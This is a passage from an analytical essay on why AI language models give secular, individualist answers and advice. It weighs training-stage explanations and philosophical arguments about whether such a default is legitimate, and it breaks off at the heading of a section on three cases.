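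Scoring also contributes to the difference between survey and advice results. On a survey scale, a model given a persona can move from one end to the other by changing a single number. Advice usually sets out several views, so a model could warn an Egyptian parent about the law and the grandparents' reaction, leave out both warnings for a Swedish parent, and still get the same rating for both replies. Pourdavood's null result therefore shows that the position behind the advice did not change, but the advice itself may still have differed.

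The choice of model explains less. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, the two Claude models adapted to a stated country better than the other models did, so not all Claude models ignore the country. Both were older than Sonnet 4, though, and a developer can change this behavior between versions.

That leaves a smaller disagreement between the two studies of advice. Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas were mostly about family duty, where a model can easily recommend a compromise with the parents. Pourdavood's covered subjects such as abortion and homosexuality, on which developers may train models to answer consistently. The shifts Jeripity Venkata found also didn't always bring the advice closer to the user's country, as the reversal for Japan suggests. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe a similar result from 2024, when Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models for advice using national personas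 and local languages. The advice varied, but mostly not in line with those countries' values.

None of these studies made all three requests to the same model about the same issue. Doing so would help show whether a model's advice reflects a lack of knowledge about a country or a tendency to give the same advice everywhere. If a model correctly predicts that most women in Lucknow would accept the match, plays such a woman convincingly, and still gives a real woman there the same advice it would give one in Stockholm, then its advice doesn't come from a lack of knowledge about India.

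## How training could produce the lean

If a model's usual advice doesn't come from ignorance of a country, it comes from how training set the model's default. After pretraining, a model learns to imitate example answers. People, or another model applying written principles, then rate the model's own answers, and the developer uses those ratings to adjust it. Each stage could produce the lean, and we would expect different evidence depending on which one did.

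| Possible cause | What should happen if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The lean is there before post-training and changes when the text changes |
| Example answers | Copies of one pretrained model diverge when they learn from different examples |
| Ratings | The lean grows during the rating stage, in the direction the raters prefer |
| Written principles | The lean changes when the developer rewrites the principles and nothing else |

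Several of these explanations could be true at once. Telling them apart requires changing one training stage while holding the others fixed, which outsiders can't do with commercial models.

### Pretraining text

If the pretraining text mostly treats a grown daughter's career as her own decision, the model will tend to do the same, even if no one intended it.

The pious and patriotic answers that Talkie gave The Economist are the most vivid evidence that training text affects a model's answers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

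But Talkie's example answers were old-fashioned too. Levine and colleagues made them from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and similar works, and etiquette manuals alone could teach a model deference. Other influences probably made Talkie more modern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers during the next stage of training, and the date filter missed some later text, so Talkie has information about the United Nations. If it still gives traditional answers, the old text may have a larger effect than it seems to.

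Comparing Talkie with 25 modern commercial models can't isolate the effect of the training text, because those models differ from Talkie in many other ways. A better comparison would be with the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained on web text, using the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. Researchers could give both models identical post-training and then ask them the WVS questions.

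*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating Talkie as a sample of people in 1930, since surviving texts overrepresent literate and well-connected people. That bias matters less here, because the question is only whether different text produces different answers. The modern web also overrepresents some people, namely those who write a lot online.

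Models seem to reflect a country's values less accurately when its language has little text online. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that the amount of digital material in a language accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how well GPT-4o reflected a country's World Values Survey answers. The shortage of text may not have caused the errors, because countries with a lot of digital text also tend to be rich and to have values closer to the models' default. A model that gave the same Western answers for every country would produce a similar correlation.

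There is firmer evidence that training text affects political answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how government control of the media influences models through their training data. They looked for state-coordinated media in public training collections, ran pretraining experiments, and audited commercial models. Across countries, models favored the government more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The pretraining experiments are important because this cross-country result is only a correlation.

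The pattern persists in newer models. The political science site Good Authority describes an audit in which GPT-5.5 answered questions about politics in 38 countries, both in English and in each country's main language. The less open a country's media, the more often the answers in its own language favored its rulers more than the English answers did. OpenAI has no obvious reason to train ChatGPT to praise the government of Turkmenistan in Turkmen, so the training text is a more plausible cause than a deliberate choice.

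The study shows that text can give a model a political slant its developer didn't choose, but it doesn't show that text made models secular or individualist. Favoring a government is different from favoring tradition, and plenty of state newspapers have promoted atheism and heavy industry.

Chinese models offer a different test because China's government requires them to embed socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral foundations questionnaire and 19 WVS questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. It compared each model's pattern of answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

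On the World Values Survey questions, the models were about 0.30 closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The study estimated this gap at roughly 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, about a tenth smaller. The developer's country made no significant difference on the moral foundations questionnaire.

The comparison doesn't measure how permissive the models are overall, because the study adjusted each respondent's ratings to have the same average and spread. A person who rates three acts 2, 4 and 6 would perfectly match a model that rates them 5, 7 and 9. The models therefore resemble Americans in which acts they find more justifiable than others, but they could still be much stricter or more lenient overall.

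A lean that appears in both American and Chinese models suggests a shared cause. Web text is the obvious candidate, but Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are also related through training on other models' output. A Chinese company that trained its model on an American model's answers could give it the American model's values.

A shared cause also explains models' lean toward self-expression better than their lean toward secularism. If web text alone made models secular, their secularism scores should vary less than they do.

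### Example answers

A pretrained model can acquire different opinions from different training datasets. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Value Drifts* with four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They trained separate copies of each model on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). During training, they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o labeled each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

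The smaller Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral reply on immigration after training on WildChat. Nearly all of this change happened in the first 9 percent of the training. When the model was trained on Alpaca instead, its neutral replies rose by 1 point and its supportive replies by 15.

The models mostly copied the tone of their training examples. Bhatia and colleagues sampled answers on these subjects and found that 72.3 percent of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. GPT-3.5 was known for noncommittal answers, and models trained on its conversations became noncommittal too. Both datasets are meant for teaching models to follow instructions, so a developer who uses one may unintentionally pass on its opinions.

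This is good causal evidence, since the pretrained model stayed the same and only the examples changed. But neutrality and support aren't secular values, and a model that has learned to be agreeable might support a plan to bring back church weddings as readily as a plan to admit more immigrants. To explain the lean, researchers would need to know whether commercial developers' training examples are secular and individualist, and developers rarely publish them.

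### How a modest majority becomes a near-uniform answer

In the next stage, people or another model compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer can use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual method assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

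If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the odds in its favor are 60/40 = 1.5, so the reward model represents their disagreement as a small difference in scores, with A's higher by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that this training approximates:

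new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β sets how strongly the scores count against the model's earlier habits. With only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to

new odds of A = old odds of A × (odds that raters prefer A)^β

Suppose answer A tells the eldest daughter to decide for herself, and answer B tells her it is her duty to stay. Before this stage, the model gives each answer half the time. Raters prefer A by 60 to 40.

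| β | New odds of A | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98% |

With β at 10, the 40 percent of people who prefer B would almost never get it. The effect is stronger if the model already favors A. If it gave A 70 percent of the time, a β of 5 would raise that to 95 percent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). Unless β is low, training of this kind produces a model that gives everyone something closer to the majority's favorite answer than to an average.

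This could help explain why models' answers are so uniform, but not why they lean the way they do. If 60 percent of raters had preferred B, the same process would have made the model consistently favor filial duty.

### What people prefer and what they get to choose from

This mechanism could produce the lean by itself only if raters preferred secular and self-expressive answers, and people in representative samples mostly don't. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. In the part of the study that used the WVS axes, one answer was balanced, two represented opposite ends of an axis, and one was a Llama model's default answer.

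In every country, people's preferences varied widely and centered on the balanced answers. Almost all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same requests in English gave secular and self-expressive answers. Only 41 percent of people had preferences at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model score on each axis.

That figure depends partly on Zhang and colleagues' decision to leave out the cases in which someone picked the Llama answer. If that answer was usually secular, as the models' answers tended to be, leaving it out could have made people look more traditional than their choices were. A devout person can also prefer a secular reply to a question about hotels.

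The study, which introduces a public collection of ratings called Community Alignment, also found a problem with how developers usually collect ratings. They have a model write several answers to a request by sampling at random, then ask people to choose. Among sets of four answers to these requests, 30 percent included a survival-oriented answer and only 15 percent included a traditional one, so people who wanted a traditional answer usually could not choose one.

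If every request were alike, 15 percent of sets would correspond to a 4 percent chance that any single answer is traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. If 60 percent of raters prefer the traditional answer and β is 5, the formula above gives new odds of (0.04/0.96) × 7.6 ≈ 0.32, so the model would still give that answer only 24 percent of the time. This assumes that the reward model learned the preference correctly, which requires enough relevant comparisons.

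The models could write the missing answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four responses that "represent diverse values", without naming any values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53 percent. Models trained on these more varied sets also became better at learning preferences for either end of each axis. The narrow range of answers was therefore a default that the ordinary procedure preserved.

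*Value Drifts* reached a similar conclusion in a different way. When Bhatia and colleagues trained models on two standard collections of ratings, the models' opinions hardly changed. The preferred and rejected answers in those collections differed mostly in style, such as length and tone, and seldom in values.

They then built a collection of answer pairs, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. Direct preference optimization, a common method, made the smaller Llama model 53 percentage points more supportive of immigration when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition. A second method, which penalizes a model for moving far from its earlier answers, changed almost nothing. That penalty works like a low β in the formula.

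Ratings can greatly amplify a lean, but in these experiments, ordinary ratings mostly didn't change what the models had learned from examples. Ordinary ratings are therefore less likely to have created the lean, at least in models trained on public collections like these. The effect could be larger in commercial models, whose developers use their own raters and instructions.

### Reward models with their own preferences

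Ratings also pass through a reward model that has its own biases. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's preferences. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-word answer. An earlier comparison covered two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human choices. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

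Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual goals higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. This difference held across 54 versions of the questions. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way, before any post-training.

Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on identical data to see whether human ratings would erase the gap. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A large gap remained in a pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

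Pretraining can affect the final model through both the probabilities the model first learned and the scores used in later training, so a lean from pretraining could be quite hard to remove.

However, the experiment doesn't suggest that pretraining makes every model individualist. Even for the Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring words included an average of 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about individual goals. For the Gemma-based models, the figures were 5 and 0. When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models, which favored "Freedom", also ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did. One-word answers are also very different from advice. A model that scores "Love" above everything could still tell the daughter to take the job, because her parents love her and would want her to be happy.

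### Written principles

Some developers write down the values they want their models to have. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-step method that Anthropic uses for Claude. The model first learns from answers revised to fit parts of a constitution. Training then rewards its answers based on feedback that applies the constitution, rather than on human choices. Beltoft and colleagues see openness as the advantage, because people can read and dispute a constitution, while human ratings leave the values unstated.

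Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was largely a list of instructions for choosing between answers. Several drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and favored the answer that most supported freedom and equality, or that discriminated least. Others favored the answer least likely to offend people from non-Western traditions or less industrialized countries.

These instructions can conflict. The most egalitarian answer to whether homosexuality is justifiable is 10 out of 10, which many people in Egypt would find offensive. If training applied the two instructions equally often, they could cancel out on this question. If it applied the first more often, the model would learn a majority preference, and training could amplify it just as it amplifies the preference of a majority of human raters.

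The 2026 constitution relies more on explanation and judgment. The many considerations it lists for Claude to weigh include people's autonomy and equal treatment, but also human relationships, communities and traditions. It also warns against reducing the world's diversity. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, emphasizes users' autonomy and intellectual freedom, and says models should present the main perspectives on contested questions. It treats tradition mostly as one of those perspectives.

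All three documents give the user a large say, which fits the high autonomy scores in Jeripity Venkata's study of advice. But a document could describe a habit rather than cause it. The study also included Gemini, which neither company's document governs.

Pourdavood's suspicion about the instruction to pick the *least* discriminatory answer is more specific, and its logic is sound. If the model must always prefer the more equal answer, 10 beats 9 and 9 beats 8, so it should always choose 10. If it only had to reject unequal treatment, 8, 9 and 10 might all be acceptable, and it would have no reason to prefer 10.

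This explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4's answers on women's rights and homosexuality. It fits the answer on incomes less well. That question is perhaps the most literal one about equality in the set, yet Claude did not go all the way to the end of the scale. A rule about equality also would not explain the extreme answers on the death penalty and army rule, although rules against cruelty or in favor of freedom might.

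Claude Opus 4.7's midpoint answers would fit a move by Anthropic from maximizing rules to weighing considerations, if there was one, but too much else differed between the two tests to know whether that was the cause. Models from companies that don't use Claude's constitution also lean toward self-expression, so its rules can't be the main cause of the shared lean. At most, they could explain why Claude goes further than other models on some questions.

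No study so far compares the same model with and without such rules. A researcher could train three copies of one pretrained model, one with "choose the answer most supportive of equality", one with "reject answers that treat people unequally", and one with neither. If Pourdavood is right, the first copy should choose the ends of scales more often than the second, mainly on questions about equality. If all three choose the ends equally often, something else is the cause, perhaps an instruction to answer with a single number.

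### Permissive values and cautious advice

Safety training could help explain why a model that calls divorce fully justifiable often avoids telling anyone to get one. Developers train models to avoid harmful replies, and which reply looks harmful depends on the question.

In a survey, condemning something is usually riskier for the company than accepting it. Rating homosexuality as never justifiable insults millions of people and is more likely to break a rule against discrimination than rating it as always justifiable. When someone asks for advice, the riskier answer is often the decisive one. If a model tells a woman to leave her husband and he hurts her, the company may face a lawsuit or a newspaper story. If the model suggests counseling and he hurts her later, the harm is harder to trace to the advice, even though the advice may have been worse.

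A rater with one instruction, to mark down the reply that could look harmful, would therefore teach both habits:

| Question | Reply the rater marks down | Habit the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Can divorce be justified?" | "Never" | Permissive stated values |
| "Should I divorce him?" | "Yes, leave now" | Cautious recommendations |

The model wouldn't need to hold two sets of values. It would only need to learn what gets marked down in each setting.

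Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The models in van Nuenen's study were cautious even about relationships they had labeled harmful. The status quo bias that Wynes's team found could have a similar source, since a recommendation to keep a policy seldom looks reckless. *Value Drifts* shows how the caution might spread. A developer who trains a model on another model's guarded answers gets a guarded model, even without doing any safety training.

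The difference could also come from the format, since advice leaves more room to hedge. Or it could come from pretraining text that contains both habits, since people often support the right to divorce and still urge a friend to think it over.

To separate these causes, a developer could ask the model the same two questions before and after safety training, both as a forced choice between "leave" and "stay" and with room for a free answer. If safety training is the cause, permissive values and cautious advice should both increase after it, and the caution should remain in the forced choice. If the model already had permissive values before safety training, the text or examples it learned from explain more of that permissiveness.

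## Whether the lean is a legitimate default

A lean that entered a model by accident could still be a good one, so finding out where the lean came from wouldn't settle whether developers should keep it.

People who call a default "legitimate" can mean three things:

- **Justified values:** there are good reasons for the values themselves.
- **Standing:** whoever set the default had the right to set it for the people it affects.
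- **User control:** users can see the default and change it.

Whether a default is justified, whether its maker had standing to set it, and whether users can change it are separate questions. A dictator who bans child marriage makes a justified rule but lacks the standing to make it. A fairly elected village council has that standing even when it makes a bad rule, such as barring divorced women from its meetings. If a chatbot has a cruel default and a clearly labeled "values" menu, users can change the default, but the menu doesn't justify it or give the chatbot's maker standing to set it.

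The lean does poorly on standing, because nobody in Lagos or Lahore chose it. The Economist, in an article quoted by Why Evolution Is True, says users have to trust a handful of giant firms to pick appropriate values. Nearly every model leans toward self-expression, which weakens a company's possible defense that, like an advice columnist, it doesn't need its audience's permission because people can go elsewhere. The standing test doesn't favor a traditional default either, since a company would have no better right to impose one.

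The lean is somewhat easier to defend on user control. Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, writes in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* that anyone can tell a chatbot in plain language to answer from a conservative, Marxist or medieval Scholastic perspective. But he adds that regular users don't know how adjustable these systems are. They also have to notice a lean before they would want to change it.

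Whether the values are justified is a harder question, and most of the philosophical arguments are about that.

### Equal rights are not a local taste

1. Everyone has certain equal rights, whatever the people around them believe.
2. Models' secular and self-expressive answers mostly express those rights.
3. Models should therefore give these answers even where most people disagree.

Not everyone accepts that such rights are universal. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, note that critics have accused even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of privileging Western liberal values. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948. But an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is right, and the drafters included P. C. Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon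 and Hansa Mehta of India. Johnson and colleagues themselves defend value pluralism, the view that conflicting values can each be legitimate without all being equally good.

Local opinion is also a poor substitute for rights. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites a World Values Survey question on whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. In New Zealand, 91 percent of respondents answered "never", compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. An adviser who followed majority opinion would tell a beaten wife in Tajikistan that her husband may have been justified.

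The claim that the lean expresses these rights is weaker. Rights cover the equal treatment of men and women, and arguably tolerance of gay people, but not how important God is or whether a son should move abroad. The Universal Declaration protects practicing a religion as well as leaving it. Having a right to do something also isn't a reason to do it. Even if the part of the lean covered by rights matters most, this argument doesn't support the rest.

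### Do models closer to the West respect rights more?

Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages. They gave the models World Values Survey questions and ranked countries by how closely their residents' answers matched each model's. They compared each model's ranking with rankings of the same countries on the five WEIRD traits, so a higher correlation means a WEIRDer model.

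Next, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models judged it to be one.

| Model | Average correlation with the five WEIRD rankings | Violations: Universal Declaration | Violations: ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Violations: Arab Charter | Violations: African Charter |
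|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 is just as WEIRD as GPT-4, but its violation rate under the Universal Declaration is almost the same as Qwen's, and Llama-3's is higher than Qwen's. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, did better than GPT-3.5 on all three regional charters. On average, BLOOM and Qwen did 1.3 points worse than the other three models on the Universal Declaration and 1.4 points better on the ASEAN declaration.

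The differences also involve few answers. The smallest rate above zero for any category of rights is 0.3 percent, which suggests about 350 answers per model. The gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM on the Universal Declaration would then be about 13 answers.

Some of the answers that the judges counted as violations describe abuses without approving of them. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in their country's elections. Other answers are plainly objectionable. BLOOM and GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, and BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

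The judges' decisions matched human ones for 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers. This is weak evidence that the judges can detect violations, because if 14 percent of the sample were violations, a judge that never found any would have agreed with the humans 86 percent of the time. GPT-4, the model with the best results, was also one of the judges.

In the study's examples, people in less WEIRD countries were more likely to give the objectionable answers, so a model that copied local averages everywhere would copy some sexism too. But the five models differ in ability and training as well as in WEIRDness, and the results don't show that respect for rights requires Western values in general. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, for example, includes a duty to respect one's parents and support them when they are in need.

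### An adviser serves the person who asks

1. Someone who gives personal advice should serve the person who asked for it.
2. Serving a person means helping her achieve her own goals.
3. The advice should therefore put her goals ahead of her family's wishes.

The duty to serve the person asking has limits, because advice affects people who aren't in the conversation. If a daughter moves abroad, her father may lose his only caregiver, and the chatbot has heard only her side. A defender could answer that her father can seek advice too, and that people rightly expect a lawyer to represent one client, not the whole family. That answer seems right for ordinary disagreements, but not if the father would be left in danger.

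The bigger problem is that an adviser can serve someone without putting her goals ahead of her family's, since one of her goals may be to be a good daughter. The defender can reply that the adviser should then help her with that, but doing so could mean advising her to stay. The argument therefore supports respecting her autonomy but gives little reason to favor individualism.

### Experiments in living

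John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society should leave room for "experiments in living". Applied to advice, the argument is:

1. People differ, and nobody knows in advance which way of life will suit whom.
2. People find out by trying different ways of life.
3. Custom and family pressure discourage them from trying.
4. An adviser should therefore encourage people to depart from custom.

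An experiment in living can go badly, and the person who tries it suffers most of the harm while everyone else learns from it. A woman who asks whether to leave her village wants advice that is good for her, whether or not society would learn from her choice. Mill would reply that choosing for oneself is part of a good life, because a person who only copies others never develops her own judgment.

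Mill accepted that customs are evidence of what earlier people learned from experience, so following one can be a sensible way to benefit from that experience. He would add that the evidence may be out of date or may not fit an unusual person.

Even if all its premises are true, Mill's argument doesn't support the same lean everywhere, because it favors whatever is rare locally. Leaving home is an experiment in a village where every daughter stays, but in Stockholm, where most people leave home young, the experiment might be to move back in with one's parents and raise three children there. A model that gave the same individualist advice everywhere would create a new custom.

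### Knowledge in traditions

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke compares each person's reason to a small private fund and advises people to draw on the much larger one that nations have built up over centuries. In the 20th century, the economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued that social rules can contain knowledge that no single mind has.

1. A custom that has lasted for generations has met more situations than any one person could think through.
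2. People never wrote down much of what it contains, so neither a user nor a model can reconstruct it.
3. An adviser should therefore give customs some weight even when it can't find a reason for them.

Customs can also last because they suit powerful people. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, but that was not evidence that it was good for girls. Burke's defenders can reply that a custom's survival is only some evidence in its favor, and that it counts for more when the people the custom burdens could have abandoned it but didn't.

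Hayek's point concerns what people know without writing it down, so a model may be unable to reconstruct the reasons for marriage customs even though it has processed more writing about them than any person could read. For example, a grandmother may know which family in the next valley treats its daughters-in-law badly, and that knowledge is in no training text.

This argument counts against careless disruption, but it doesn't require obedience to tradition. In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton imagines a reformer who wants to remove a fence because he can't see the use of it. Chesterton would let him remove it once he can explain why somebody put it there. A model that explains what arranged marriages do for families, and then advises against one, has passed Chesterton's test. Hayek also wanted individuals to be free to break customary rules, because that is how the rules improve.

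### Things worth keeping

The philosopher G. A. Cohen was a socialist, but his essay *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favor of valuable things that already exist.

1. Some existing things are valuable in themselves, not just for what they produce.
2. To value such a thing is to want to keep *it*, even when something slightly better could replace it.
3. Advice that only compares the benefits of each option therefore leaves out a reason to keep what is there.

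Suppose a man asks whether to close the bakery his family has run for 90 years and open a franchise that would earn 5 percent more. A model that compares the incomes would recommend the franchise. On Cohen's view, that advice would leave out something the man probably feels.

Even if the bakery has no value beyond what people feel about it, as a skeptic could say, the advice hardly changes, because the man's feelings are still a reason for him. A more serious worry is that Cohen's bias would have prevented many things people now treasure, since every old bakery replaced something. Cohen can reply that a large enough improvement outweighs the bias.

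Cohen didn't extend this protection to injustice, because injustice isn't valuable. His argument could justify keeping a festival, a dialect or a family recipe, but not a rule that only sons inherit. It mostly counts against seeking novelty, and would justify some of the status quo bias that models already show.

### Duties that come with roles

Communitarian philosophers such as Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre argue that people don't first exist as independent choosers and then pick up attachments. Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames interpret Confucian ethics similarly, as holding that a person's roles as daughter, sister or neighbor make her who she is.

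1. A person's identity consists partly of roles she never chose.
2. Those roles bring duties that don't depend on her consent.
3. Advice that treats the duties as one preference among others therefore misdescribes her situation.

A liberal can object that a woman who asks "Should I stay with my parents?" has already stepped back from her role as a daughter and is deciding whether to accept it. Communitarians answer that she never steps back from all her roles at once. She may, for example, question her duties as a daughter because she is also a mother.

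Duties that people never consented to are more troubling, because they have been used to keep servants, wives and lower castes subordinate. Confucian texts offer a partial reply. The *Analects* tells children to remonstrate gently with parents who are in the wrong, and the *Xunzi* lists cases in which a good son should disobey. Role duties are also mutual, so a father who abuses his daughter has failed in his own role. A model could therefore take duties to parents seriously without treating every parental command as binding. But it would still have to decide when a duty has become exploitation, and the parents and the daughter may disagree about that.

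### One adviser for a billion people

The other arguments ask whether a piece of advice is good. This one could succeed even if every individual piece of advice were good:

1. Models' advice is more uniform than the advice people would otherwise get.
2. People's values and choices move toward the advice they receive.
3. A variety of good ways of life is worth keeping.
4. A uniform lean therefore does harm when a very large number of people consult the same few models.

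There is decent evidence that models are uniform in their values and arguments. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) maps people and models together by ten values. People form five clusters, from the curious to the authority-minded, and countries differ mainly in how many of their people belong to each. The models sit close together at the edge of the map. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of essays for 195 New York Times debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments appeared only once within their debate, compared with 3.4 percent for models writing without special instructions.

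Seventy-seven percent of the models' main arguments overlapped substantially with a human one. A defender of the models could cite this to show that they weren't saying anything strange, but variety can also shrink when everyone repeats the same few reasonable points.

Variety isn't always good. Ending forced marriage would make the world less varied but better. The argument for variety is only persuasive when all the ways of life in question are acceptable, such as living with one's parents and living alone. It also counts equally against a uniform *traditional* default, so it is an objection to uniformity rather than to individualism.

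### Whether models change what users value

The variety argument depends on models influencing people's opinions, and experiments show that they can when someone designs them to. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. The opinions of those who used a writing assistant that favored one side moved toward that side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar results from two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

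Some of these effects last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later.

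The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift the same way on their own. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Ratings didn't change after neutral conversations on unrelated matters, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would have the same effect as a persuasive one.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. The researchers had 200 American adults write advice on real dilemmas. In one, a 23-year-old wanted to move out, but he paid half the household's rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability. Participants either discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or read a fixed AI-written summary of it. The researchers instructed the chatbots not to recommend anything or advocate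 any values.

After the conversations, participants put more weight on personal than on social values, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale compared with those who read the summary. The difference was gone after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. A short-lived effect could still matter if people consult a chatbot just before they decide.

The models' lean may not have caused this effect. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading did, and a few more minutes of thinking about someone's career might have the same result. Talking to a friend might too, but the study didn't test that. The shift also came mainly from *self-enhancement*, which covers power and achievement, rather than from openness to change. Rahman and colleagues didn't score tradition separately or record whether participants advised the young man to move out or stay.

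*LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about tradition by examining what people write. The study recruited 465 people in India and the United States. Some wrote comments on hostile online threads about same-sex marriage and Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to be more constructive. The rewritten comments expressed less tradition, conformity and security than the originals, and more benevolence and universalism.

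GPT-4 often changed the writer's position as well. One Indian participant wrote that legalizing gay marriage would harm the country's heritage and culture, and GPT-4 rewrote the comment to say that it wouldn't necessarily. Most prompts included the writer's nationality and stance. When other people compared the two versions, opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam found the human ones closer to their values, while supporters preferred GPT-4's.

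Some of this may be unavoidable, since a comment that insults Muslims can't become respectful without losing some of its content. But an appeal to heritage isn't an insult and is easy to write politely.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 Indians and Americans wrote about their favorite food, festival and celebrity, and wrote an email asking a boss for leave. When they had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, the Indians wrote more like the Americans and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

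Neither writing study shows that anyone came to care less about tradition. Someone can send a comment that GPT-4 has made more liberal and remain as conservative as before. Testing for a change in values would take a long experiment, preferably in countries such as Nigeria or India. Researchers could randomly assign people a chatbot with the usual default, one that gives more weight to tradition, or no chatbot, and follow them for a year. They would need to measure how much people value tradition and, separately, conformity, as well as behavior such as religious practice and support for parents. For now, the premise that chatbots influence people is well supported for deliberate persuasion, plausible for ordinary advice, and untested for tradition.

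### Three cases

The arguments apply with different force to different requests.

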